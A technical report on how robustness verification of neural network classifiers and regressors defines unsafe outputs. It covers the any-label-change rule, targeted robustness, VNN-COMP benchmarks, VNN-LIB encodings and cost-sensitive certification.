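# Deciding which output changes of a classifier or regressor count as unsafe

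## What an output specification says

A machine learning model is robust if small changes to its input do not move its output outside a set of acceptable outputs. Most models that people check for robustness are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters that training adjusts to fit a set of examples. A classifier computes a score for each label in a fixed list, such as the ten digits, and predicts the label with the highest score. A regressor outputs a quantity, such as a distance or the remaining life of an engine.

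*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces the surge of interest in robustness to a paper on image classifiers by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too faint for a person to notice could alter the label an accurate network gave an image. Such a change to an input is called a perturbation. An attacker may design one, but noisy sensors and worn parts also perturb inputs. Testing every perturbation is infeasible because even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ close neighbours, according to Mu and Lim (2025) in *Get Global Guarantees*. Researchers have therefore built verification tools, which are programs that try to prove a property of all the neighbours at once.

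A proof needs an exact claim, and a robustness claim has two clauses. The input clause fixes which inputs are allowed, and the output clause fixes which outputs are acceptable for them. The survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, puts both in one line:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

Here f is the model, X is the set of allowed inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. This report calls the requirement that f(x) lie in Y the output specification, and calls Y the safe output set. Any output outside Y is a violation, an allowed input that produces one is a counterexample, and a proof that no counterexample exists is a certificate. X is usually the set of all inputs within some distance ε of a given input x₀, in which case the property is called local robustness.

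The input and output clauses are also separate in the files that verification tools read. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in VNN-LIB, the field's common query language. A block of lines confines each input between two bounds, and a single line at the end states that output 0 is at most output 1. That last line describes a violation, because the tools search for an input that satisfies everything in the file. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that whoever writes the query therefore has to negate the property by hand. If label 0 is the right answer, the tool looks for an input on which label 1 scores at least as high as label 0. For an image classifier with 792 inputs and 10 labels, the full query runs to a couple of thousand lines, but the output clause contains only nine comparisons between scores.

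### The default safe sets

For a classifier, nearly everyone starts from the same safe set. Pick a reference label r. An output y, which is a list of scores, is safe if

yᵣ > yⱼ for every other label j.

Under the any-label-change rule, a switch to any other label is a violation. The difference yᵣ − yⱼ is the margin over label j, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, express the rule as a requirement that the smallest margin be greater than zero. Cordeiro and colleagues class local robustness as a geometric property, one that does not depend on what the data mean. It is popular largely because people can specify it without knowing what the labels stand for.

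A regressor has no labels to compare, so the default specification uses a reference value t and a tolerance τ, the largest error allowed. An output y is safe if |y − t| ≤ τ.

Both defaults have the same algebraic form. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, work with networks whose parameters are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, but their safe set is an ordinary one:

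S = {y : Cy + d ≥ 0}

Each row of the matrix C, together with one entry of the vector d, gives one linear inequality on the output, and all of them must hold. For a classifier with three labels, the first being the reference, the rows of C are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) and d is zero. This gives y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0, which are the two margins. Wicker and colleagues describe a matrix with −1 for the true label and 1 for the attacker's chosen label, which expresses the attacker's goal, so a safe set needs the opposite signs. The sign ≥ also allows ties, which the strict version does not. For a regressor with one output, reference value t and tolerance τ, C has the rows 1 and −1, and d has the entries τ − t and τ + t. If t is 100 and τ is 5, the inequalities are y − 95 ≥ 0 and 105 − y ≥ 0, so the output must lie between 95 and 105.

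The region that satisfies all of a set of linear inequalities is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Liu and colleagues base their account of verification on these shapes and allow the safe set to be either a polytope or everything outside one. The second option matters when more than one label is acceptable.

### Wrong outputs and changed outputs

Both defaults require a choice of reference, which can be either the truth, meaning the label or value that the dataset records for x₀, or the model's own prediction for x₀. Papers use both, often under the same name. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) define classification robustness with the dataset's label in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. Ren and colleagues use the network's own label, as do Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification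 Algorithm*. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues checked networks that diagnose faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn the satellite. They note that a machine-learning standard now in preparation for aviation uses the name "stability" for the property, which is arguably the better word for this version.

Using the model's own prediction or the true label as the reference makes no difference when the model classifies x₀ correctly. But suppose the image shows a 7, the model labels it 1, and a slight perturbation changes the prediction to 7. This correction is a violation if the reference is the model's own prediction. Under the true label, the perturbed output is safe, and x₀ itself is the counterexample because it is always among the allowed inputs. Mu and Lim discuss this problem, ask whether the original image should then count as an adversarial input for the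 perturbed one, and adopt a definition under which only correctly classified inputs can have adversarial examples.

Changing a wrong prediction to a right one can also be harmful. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) uses the term "hypocritical examples" for perturbations designed to make this change, which could make a flawed model look sound when it is checked. A specification based on the true label accepts all the resulting outputs, and flags the model only if someone also checks its output on the unperturbed input.

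Casadio and colleagues argue for using the model's own output as the reference during training. Training usually has one term that rewards accuracy and another that rewards robustness. If the robustness term also compares outputs with the true label, it penalises a network that is steady but wrong, so the two terms no longer measure different things. This is a good reason to keep the terms separate in training, but a weaker one when somebody is going to rely on the certificate, because a model can be certified as stable and still be wrong on every allowed input.

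For a regressor, the range of safe outputs depends on whether the tolerance is measured from the true value or from the model's own output. Suppose the true value is 100, the model's output for x₀ is 104, and the tolerance is 5. The safe outputs run from 95 to 105 under the first specification and from 99 to 109 under the second, so an output of 107 is a violation only under the first. Under the second, the error relative to the true value can reach the original error plus the tolerance, which is 9 here.

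The reference can also be the true label of the perturbed input. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort the literature by what it compares the new prediction with: the old prediction, the true label of the old input, or the true label of the new one. All three comparisons agree if the model was right about the original input and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Otherwise they can give very different results. In one of the paper's settings, the inputs are random strings of bits, and both the true rule and the learned rule output 1 exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 4 bits and the learned rule on 100. By the paper's formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the model's prediction, but no more than 5 to reach an input that the model gets wrong. Flipping a few bits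 makes the true answer 1 while the model still outputs 0, so the model is wrong because its output didn't change.

For this reason, Diochnos and colleagues recommend using the true label of the perturbed input as the default. This version is usually impossible to measure because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, nobody has labels for the perturbed inputs. In practice, specifications use the true label of x₀ or the model's own label for it, and rely on ε being small enough that the true label does not change.

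### Bounding the label, the confidence or the change

An output specification for a classifier does not have to refer to the label with the highest score. Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions of robustness implied by different training methods. In the table, x is any input within ε of x₀.

| Definition | Requirement | What it bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification robustness | the true label has the highest score in f(x) | the label |
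| Strong classification robustness | the true label's probability in f(x) exceeds η | the confidence in the true label |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | the size of the change in the output |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ | the change in the output relative to the change in the input |

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because no allowed input is further than ε from x₀. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to jump abruptly very close to x₀, as long as the jump is no bigger than δ. Strong classification robustness implies ordinary classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since a label with more than half the probability must be the most likely one. If η is 0.5 or below, the classifier can still choose another label.

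The two label-based definitions do not imply the two distance-based ones, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues show this with handwritten digits. If a network gives a 7 a probability of 85%, a drop to 83% is acceptable under both kinds of definition, and a drop to 45% that makes 9 the top label violates both. The definitions disagree when the network classifies a digit as a 7 with a probability of only 51%. A perturbation that raises this to 91% keeps the label but changes the output greatly, so it violates only standard robustness. One that lowers it to 49% changes the label but hardly changes the output, so it violates only classification robustness. If no score can move by more than δ, the top score's margin over any other score can shrink by at most 2δ. Standard robustness therefore guarantees that the label stays the same wherever the smallest margin at x₀ is greater than 2δ, but not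 elsewhere.

In practice, a network can meet standard robustness on far more images than classification robustness. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs, then checked them on 200 test images with the verification tool Marabou. A clothing network trained for Lipschitz robustness met standard robustness on 100% of the images and classification robustness on 34%. For the traffic-sign network, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Their δ was 10, on scores that could range from −100 to 100, so a label could easily change within that limit. No network met the Lipschitz requirement itself on any image.

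Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both label-based definitions. If two images in a dataset have different labels and lie within ε of some common input, classification robustness requires two different labels for that input, which no model can satisfy. This doesn't show that the distance-based definitions make better safety claims, because a system that acts on the predicted label behaves differently at 49% than at 51%, even though the scores barely differ. Classification robustness also has no second parameter, and Casadio and colleagues concede that it is the easiest of the four definitions to interpret. The question hardly comes up for a regressor, because a tolerance around the model's own output is already standard robustness.

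Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other, but a tool that can decide questions about one can be made to decide questions about the other. Wurm (2024) proves in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that adding some simple components to the network converts a question about standard robustness into one about classification robustness, and vice versa. For the first conversion, he measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate.

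### Targeted and untargeted violations

The any-label-change rule treats all wrong labels alike. One of the networks that Longuet and colleagues checked has four labels for a type of wheel fault: absent, or present at one of three levels of urgency. On unperturbed data, the full diagnostic algorithm labelled 19.2% of the level-2 faults of this type as level 3 and none as healthy. The rule treats a switch from level 2 to level 3 and a switch from level 3 to "absent" as equal violations.

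*SoK* (2024) calls an adversarial example untargeted if it makes the model output any wrong label, and targeted if it makes the model output a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. A specification that forbids any label change guards against untargeted violations. A specification can instead forbid only certain wrong labels, a property that Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) call targeted robustness in *DeepSafe*. One advantage of this property is that it may still be provable when robustness against every wrong label can't be proved. On a network for aircraft collision avoidance, they examined 40 regions of the input space and proved 18 of them safe against every wrong label. For another 9, they proved safety against some wrong labels, but the tool ran out of time on the rest.

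Their motivating example is a car's camera system that labels traffic lights green, yellow or red. It should never label a green light red, or a red light green, but labelling a green light yellow may be tolerable. Write G, Y and R for the three scores, and take a light that is really green. Under the default, the safe set is

G > Y and G > R.

Under the tolerant rule the only forbidden result is that red wins, so the safe set is

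G > R or Y > R.

Gopinath and colleagues actually run a slightly different check. For each wrong label, their tool looks for an input on which that label scores at least as high as the right one. If green is the right label and the tool finds no such input for red, then green outscores red everywhere in the region, and red can never win. But green can lose to red while yellow beats them both, so they acknowledge that a counterexample to this check need not be a true targeted one. Some invented scores illustrate the three conditions.

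| G | Y | R | Predicted label | Default | G > R | Tolerant rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | green | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | yellow | violation | safe | safe |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | yellow | violation | violation | safe |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | red | violation | violation | violation |

The default safe set is a polytope. Because the tolerant rule uses "or", its safe set is a union of two half-spaces, which is not convex, so no list of linear inequalities that must all hold can describe it. Its complement is a polytope, however, given by R ≥ G and R ≥ Y. Liu and colleagues allow for this case by admitting safe sets that consist of everything outside a polytope. A tool that searches for violations needs only those two inequalities in a single query. A violation of the default rule is Y ≥ G or R ≥ G, which Gopinath and colleagues handle by running a separate search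 for each wrong label. The tolerant rule is therefore no harder to state or to pose to a verifier than the default.

Such a specification requires more decisions, because the safe set above covers only a green light. For a red light, the output must not be green, so the safe set is R > G or Y > G. Three labels allow six possible changes, and the example settles three of them. Green to red and red to green are unsafe, and green to yellow is acceptable. The example leaves open whether a car may mistake a red light for yellow, or a yellow light for red or green. Ten digits allow 90 changes, and a cost matrix, a table giving the harm of each change, requires an amount for each one instead of the yes or no used in the traffic-light rule.

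## Verification benchmarks and the any-label-change rule

To write a cost matrix, somebody has to know what each label is for. Most classification benchmarks for verification tools use the any-label-change rule, which doesn't require that knowledge. The best-known collection of benchmarks belongs to the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual contest that began in 2020. The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in its extended track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Participants voted on the split, and a benchmark needed votes from at least half of them to enter the regular track.

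A benchmark is a set of instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Eight of the 25 benchmarks apply the any-label-change rule to networks with ten or more labels.

| Benchmark | 2025 track | Labels | Allowed inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
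| CIFAR-100 | regular | 100 | photographs with slightly altered pixels |
| TinyImageNet | regular | 200 | photographs with slightly altered pixels |
| CORA | regular | 10 | digits, house numbers or photographs within a given set |
| MetaRoom | regular | 20 | views of a room after a tiny camera movement |
| Distribution shift | regular | 10 | slanted versions of a handwritten digit |
| ViT | extended | 10 | photographs with each pixel value altered by up to 1/255 of its range |
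| VGGNet16 | extended | 1,000 | photographs with anything from one pixel to the whole image altered |
| Traffic signs | extended | 43 | road signs with each pixel value altered by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 |

Another 13 benchmarks have a different safe output set.

| Benchmark | 2025 track | Safe outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | regular | turn advisories that satisfy hand-written properties |
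| safeNLP | regular | the "positive" label, for sentences that should have it |
| cGAN | regular | a distance close to the one requested |
| NN4Sys | regular | a value within error bounds, or a larger value for the larger of two inputs |
| LinearizeNN | regular | a value close to a linear function of the input |
| Collins RUL CNN | regular | a remaining lifetime in an expected range, or one that moves in the right direction |
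| cersyve | regular | values that satisfy two conditions for keeping a controlled system safe |
| TLL Verify Bench | regular | a value on one side of a random threshold |
| SAT ReLU | regular | anything except outputs that encode a solution to a logic formula |
| SoundnessBench | regular | artificial sets, with counterexamples that are hard to find |
| ml4acopf | extended | power-grid settings that break physical limits by no more than a tolerance |
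| LSNC-ReLU | extended | values that show a drone's controller to be stable |
| YOLO | extended | at least one detection box that still identifies the object |

Relusplitter, in the extended track, falls under both headings. It consists of networks from older benchmarks, rewritten to be harder to verify, with their original specifications. Some of these specifications come from ACAS Xu and the rest from image classifiers. The last three benchmarks, MalBeWare, CCTSDB and Collins Aerospace, have no description.

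A minority of the benchmarks use the any-label-change rule, but most of those in the second table use networks that output quantities. All the described benchmarks whose networks choose between more than two labels follow the rule, except ACAS Xu, YOLO and the part of Relusplitter taken from ACAS Xu.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, in which the rule had a larger role. The competition had 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. ViT, VGGNet16 and traffic signs moved up to the regular track, which also gained a new image benchmark with the same rule. The track's nine image benchmarks with this rule supply 1,075 of its 3,373 instances, and safeNLP supplies another 1,080, so 64% of the instances test only whether the expected label keeps the highest score. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN,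 settled 3,164 regular instances, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Seven of the 30 benchmarks have no description, including the three that had none in 2025.

### How the file encodes the rule

The competition's specifications are VNN-LIB files, which describe violations. TinyImageNet, with its 200 labels, shows how somebody gets from the rule to the file.

1. Write the input clause. The network has 9,408 input values, and each needs a lower and an upper bound, which makes 18,816 bounds.
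2. Write the safe output set. The reference label r must outscore each of the 199 other labels, so yᵣ > yⱼ has to hold for every j other than r.
3. Negate it. If the 199 inequalities do not all hold, at least one fails. The file therefore lists 199 comparisons of the form yⱼ ≥ yᵣ with "or" between them.

In general a network with K labels needs K − 1 comparisons. The three-label traffic light from the previous section needs two. If output Y0 is the score for green, Y1 for yellow and Y2 for red, the file for a green light ends with this line:

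```
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2)))
```

Kaulen and colleagues state this form as a competition rule. The file for a robustness property must be a disjunction, a list of comparisons joined by "or", in which any other class outscores the original class. A tool must rule out every comparison in the list to produce a certificate, but needs to satisfy only one to produce a counterexample.

The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it themselves. This is difficult because the rule puts the boundary of the safe set exactly where two scores are equal, so rounding error can change the result. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They scored the contest twice, once with exact comparisons and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers from one tool, SobolBox,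 rose from 55 to 437, because counterexamples that had narrowly failed now counted against its claims of safety. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues settled on a compromise in which a counterexample whose output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

The file format doesn't force anyone to treat all wrong labels alike. The competition accepts groups of comparisons in which every member must hold, with "or" between the groups. The tolerant traffic-light rule, under which only a win for red is a violation, needs a single group:

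```
(assert (and (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y1 Y2)))
```

### Forty-three traffic signs

The traffic-sign benchmark is an applied example of equal treatment of label changes. Its three networks sort photographs of German road signs into 43 labels, including eight speed limits and the stop sign. With three test images per network and five perturbation sizes, the benchmark has 45 instances.

If the image shows a stop sign, the file contains 42 comparisons, one for each other sign. The comparison for the 120 km/h limit has the same form as the one for "give way", although a car that gives way at least slows down. Misreading a 50 km/h sign as 120 could kill the passengers, while misreading it as 30 would delay them. The any-label-change rule treats both errors as equal violations, and it treats confusing two neighbouring speed limits as equal to missing a stop sign.

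Treating all label changes equally also makes counterexamples less informative. Suppose a tool finds a slight change that makes the classifier label the stop sign as "give way". The tool scores its 10 points and can stop searching, but the user still doesn't know whether another slight change would produce the label for a 120 km/h limit. To find out, the user has to run a separate query for each label, as Gopinath and colleagues did for aircraft.

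The same file could hold a more selective specification. If the only unsafe readings of a 50 km/h sign were the five higher speed limits in the dataset, the file would need five groups of 42 comparisons. Each group would state that one of those limits scores at least as high as every other label. Justifying the list is the difficult part, because "End of all restrictions" might also belong on it, and perhaps very low limits on a motorway, where sudden braking is dangerous.

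### Reasons for the default

Anyone with a labelled dataset can apply the any-label-change rule. A script picks an image, looks up its label and writes one comparison for each other label. Writing the ACAS Xu properties took more expertise. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated the original ones.

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) argue in *The CAISAR Platform* that a functional specification, which states what the model should do, is often impractical or even impossible for images and text. "If the image shows a stop sign, the output must be *stop*" is a clear requirement in English, but nobody has a formula for the arrays of pixels that show a stop sign. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image whose label somebody already knows. Alberti and colleagues still consider the field too narrowly focused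 on robustness, and their platform, CAISAR, translates specifications from a richer language into queries for existing tools.

Their argument is good for the input clause, but it doesn't carry over to the output clause. A traffic-sign network may have thousands of inputs that mean nothing individually, but it has only 43 labels, and a driving instructor could explain each one. Somebody could list the unsafe misreadings of a stop sign without any formula for pixels. The obstacles are the amount of work and the lack of a definite application. TinyImageNet allows 39,800 changes from one label to another, and the harm of each depends on what the classifier is for, which a collection of assorted photographs doesn't specify.

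The rule also makes results comparable. Developers can test new tools on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which date from the 2022 contest. Researchers can summarize a network with two percentages. Standard accuracy is the share of test images the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which a tool has also proved robustness. If each laboratory used its own cost matrix, certified accuracies from different laboratories would measure different things.

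The any-label-change rule works well for a contest between tools, where the meaning of the labels hardly matters. Benchmark proposers select problems of the right difficulty. For ViT, they dropped every image for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple method gave a proof. For CIFAR-100, they dropped the images that were easy to prove and kept a small share, about 18%, with known counterexamples to help detect faulty tools. Because of this selection, the ratio of proofs to counterexamples in the results is poor evidence of how robust the networks are, let alone how safe.

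Proofs of robustness also have a role outside contests. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks. For a user who wants such a proof as evidence of safety, the default any-label-change rule is also attractive because it looks cautious.

### Whether the rule is cautious

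The claim that the any-label-change rule is cautious rests on a short deduction. Let r be the original prediction, and let A be the set of labels that would be acceptable for every allowed input. If r belongs to A and a certificate shows that the network predicts r on every allowed input, then every prediction belongs to A. The label never changes, so no harmful change can occur. The deduction doesn't require knowing what else A contains, so the rule works without knowledge of the application.

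The deduction is valid, so satisfying the any-label-change rule is sufficient for the safety of a single prediction around that one input, but it isn't necessary. If the acceptable set A contains both the 30 km/h and 50 km/h limits, a network whose output switches between the two fails the check even though all its outputs are acceptable. A counterexample to the rule is therefore not by itself evidence of danger.

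An unnecessarily strict requirement would be harmless if networks could meet it for free, but they pay for robustness in accuracy. The new benchmark in the 2026 contest includes two networks of the same design, both trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with the same method for making robustness easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues report these figures:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
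| --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |

The network trained to withstand larger perturbations mislabels 26 more of every 100 unperturbed photographs than the other network. In a real application some of those errors would do harm, so a developer who trains for the strictest rule out of caution may end up with a more dangerous system. The figures do not show how much accuracy a more tolerant rule would recover, because both networks were held to the same rule and differ only in the size of the perturbations.

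The other weak point is the assumption that r was acceptable to begin with. The least accurate of the three traffic-sign networks labels 81.54% of German signs correctly. The proposers drew its three test images at random and do not mention excluding any that it misclassifies. At that accuracy, the network has about a 46% chance of misclassifying at least one of three random images. If the reference is the network's own prediction, a tool might certify that the network will keep reading a particular stop sign as a speed limit under any slight change, and the rule would count that as safe.

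Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only images that the network labels correctly. This matters most when the network's accuracy is low. The two TinyImageNet networks in the new benchmark have standard accuracies of 41.21% and 41.89%, so more than half of the predictions that a stability certificate might protect are wrong.

A certificate also doesn't apply to inputs outside its range. If a tool proved all 45 traffic-sign instances, the result would cover only inputs close to three photographs per network, while a car would encounter other signs and other weather.

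### What the file format allows

The first version of VNN-LIB was designed with local robustness in mind, according to Alberti and colleagues, so it suited the any-label-change rule well. A file could refer to only one network, with one input and one output, and the usual specification compared output values with each other or with constants. People who wanted a different kind of safe set had to alter the network.

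LinearizeNN is the clearest case. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its proposers had approximated the network by a set of simple linear formulas, each valid in one region of the input space. They wanted to verify that the network stays close to the formulas. The safe output set therefore moves with the input:

Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

Here Ax + b is the linear formula, and l and u are the lowest and highest deviations from it that the specification accepts. Bounds that contained x were a problem for the tools of the time, so the proposers added a skip connection, an extra path that carries the input values unchanged to the end of the network, and another linear layer after it.

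For example, suppose a network has one input x, and its output y must lie between 2x + 0.5 and 2x + 1.5. The skip connection makes x available next to y, so the added layer can compute z = y − 2x. The requirement becomes 0.5 ≤ z ≤ 1.5. Both bounds are now constants, which any tool can accept. However, the tool then verifies a modified network that won't be installed in an aircraft. Roy and colleagues object for the same reason to a similar workaround, merging several networks into one before verification.

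Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB removes much of the need for such surgery. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced it on 14 December 2025. Its grammar lets a comparison combine inputs, outputs and constants through addition, subtraction and multiplication. The violation in the made-up example takes one line and leaves the network alone:

```
(assert (or (< Y[0] (+ (* 2.0 X[0]) 0.5))
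            (> Y[0] (+ (* 2.0 X[0]) 1.5))))
```

It is unclear whether version 1.0 already allowed this. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic, but Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so the developers of each tool decided what it would read, and people proposing a benchmark could rely only on features that every tool supported.

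The larger change is that a file can now name several networks, or several copies of one network, and relate their outputs. With two copies, a user can require a larger output for a larger input, as NN4Sys does, or require that any two nearby inputs get the same label, without picking a reference image. With two versions of a network, the user can require that retraining has not changed its answers. A network may also have several outputs of different kinds, such as a label and the box around the detected object. A specification could then count a wrong label as a violation only if the box is large, which often means the object is close.

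Tools are still adding support for version 2.0 of the language. In 2026 every regular benchmark came in both versions, and a tool that could not handle an expression in version 2.0 used version 1.0 instead. Four extended benchmarks existed only in version 2.0, including one on adaptive cruise control and two derived from ACAS Xu. The organisers hope to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

The user still has to decide what belongs in the safe set. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query still has a yes-or-no answer, and its writer has to describe the violation by hand. Some safe sets also can't be expressed directly. For instance, the grammar has no sine or cosine, so the power-grid benchmark still needs extra network layers to compute the physical limits that its specification refers to.

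## Digit readers and malware detectors: giving each label change a cost

A certificate can take account of which label changes do harm. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) used a cost matrix both to train a network and to prove its robustness. They argued that in security settings an attacker benefits from only some label changes, so a network trained to resist all of them uses much of its capacity on changes that nobody has a reason to cause. According to Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang and Evans's method was the only earlier one that offered both certification and training for unequal costs.

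### From the matrix to the certificate

In Zhang and Evans's matrix, the entry Cⱼₖ is the harm done when a perturbation makes the network label an image of j as k. In the simplest version every entry is 0 or 1, and the row for j amounts to a list of harmful labels:

Ωⱼ = {k : Cⱼₖ ≠ 0}

For an image x with true label j, the ideal check would find the smallest margin over each harmful label that any allowed perturbation can produce. Computing this exactly is too slow. Zhang and Evans instead use a method by Wong and Kolter, which encloses all the outputs that the network can reach in a larger but simpler region and gives a lower bound on the margin, written here as Jⱼₖ(x). The image counts as certified if

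Jⱼₖ(x) ≥ 0 for every k in Ωⱼ.

The any-label-change rule is the special case where Ωⱼ contains every other label. Removing labels from Ωⱼ removes conditions, so any image that passes the full test also passes the selective one.

The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images that fail this test, among images whose row contains at least one harmful label. When the entries are amounts instead of zeros and ones, Zhang and Evans report a robust cost: they add up the costs of all the harmful labels whose bound is negative for each image, then average over the images. If reading a 4 as an 8 costs 16, reading it as a 9 costs 25, and only the bound for 9 is negative, the image contributes 25.

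Training minimises the sum of two terms:

(ordinary classification loss) + α · Σⱼ (average over images of j of log(1 + Σₖ Cⱼₖ exp(−Jⱼₖ(x))))

exp(−Jⱼₖ(x)) is large when the bound is negative and close to zero when the bound is large and positive. Training therefore raises the bounds for harmful changes, with more emphasis on those with a higher cost. Changes with a cost of zero drop out of the second term. The weight α balances robustness against accuracy on unperturbed images.

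The size of each cost affects the training and the average cost, but the certificate depends only on which entries are zero. Someone who only wants a certificate therefore needs to list the harmful changes but doesn't have to decide how much each one costs.

### Results for digits and photographs

Zhang and Evans tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their baseline was a network of the same design, trained with Wong and Kolter's method to resist all 90 label changes. It mislabelled 3.39% of the unperturbed test digits, and 13.80% failed the any-label-change test. They then trained a separate network for each cost matrix. The table gives the share of relevant images on which each network could not be certified.

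| Harmful changes | Number out of 90 | Baseline | Cost-sensitive training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 6 read as 5 | 1 | 3.55% | 0.42% |
| any other digit read as 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| ten changes picked at random | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% |
| the ten changes the baseline resisted worst | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% |
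| any odd digit read as another digit | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% |

Accuracy on unperturbed digits hardly moved. The networks trained for these and the other zero-or-one matrices mislabelled between 2.49% and 3.52% of them.

The error generally falls most with sparse matrices, which have few nonzero entries. It falls by 90% when the only harmful change is from 4 to 9, but by only 31% when every change from an odd digit counts. A likely reason is that moving the boundary between 4 and 9 away from the 4s protects them but brings the boundary closer to the 9s. If only the change from 4 to 9 has a cost, training can move the boundary as far as the accuracy term allows. The odd-digit matrix includes both 3 read as 5 and 5 read as 3, so moving the boundary between 3 and 5 reduces one error and increases the other.

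The drop in error depends on more than the number of entries. Four of the matrices in the table have nine or ten entries, yet the error falls by 94% for digits read as 1, by 74% for misread 8s, by 56% for the ten random changes and by 37% for the ten hardest ones. A matrix with a single row or column lets training enlarge or shrink the region of inputs read as one digit. The ten hardest changes start from about six different digits, and resizing one digit's region doesn't protect against all of them.

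To fill a cost matrix with amounts of different sizes, Zhang and Evans imagined a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Only changes to a larger digit have a cost, which is the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 9 costs 64 and reading an 8 as a 9 costs 1. The average robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. With the opposite matrix, which penalises only changes to a smaller digit, it fell from 3.344 to 1.549. These costs differ from a bank's losses because a forger gains in proportion to the difference between the digits, not its square, and gains far more from turning a 1 into a 2 in the thousands column than from turning a 1 into a 9 in the units. The network can't account for this if its input is a single digit, which doesn't show the column.

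Ordinary cost-sensitive training, which accounts for costs but ignores perturbations, doesn't help here. On a version of the forger's matrix, it cut the average cost of errors on unperturbed digits from 0.054 to 0.016, but the robust cost stayed at 85.197, the same as for a network with no special training. That is the maximum for this matrix, reached when the certification method cannot rule out any harmful change on any image. The bounds are loose for networks not trained for certification, so a real attacker might not manage all those changes. Cost-sensitive robust training reduced the robust cost to 0.915.

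On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, Zhang and Evans allowed pixel changes of up to 2/255. The share of frogs they could not certify against a change to "bird" fell from 19.90% to 1.20%. The share fell from 57.20% to 28.90% for changes from dog to any other label, and from 16.67% to 7.42% for changes from any animal to any vehicle.

The cost-sensitive networks were also more accurate on unperturbed photographs, mislabelling between 24.80% and 31.55% of them, compared with 31.80% for the baseline. A more tolerant rule can therefore recover up to seven percentage points of the accuracy lost in making a network robust. Some of this gain may instead come from Zhang and Evans's training objective, which, unlike the baseline's, has a separate term for accuracy on unperturbed images.

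### Stricter than "never predict red"

Like Gopinath and colleagues' check, the certificate compares the score of each harmful label with that of the true label and ignores the other labels. Suppose a perturbed image of a green traffic light scores 1.0 for green, 1.5 for red and 2.0 for yellow, and red is the only harmful label. The network predicts yellow, which is acceptable, but the image fails because red scores higher than green.

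The error rates in the table above are upper limits, both because Jⱼₖ(x) may underestimate the true margin and because a tolerated label may outscore the harmful one. An exact test would require the highest score outside Ωⱼ to exceed every score inside it for every allowed input. The competition's file format accepts grouped comparisons, which can express this requirement. The two tests coincide when every wrong label is harmful or when there are only two labels.

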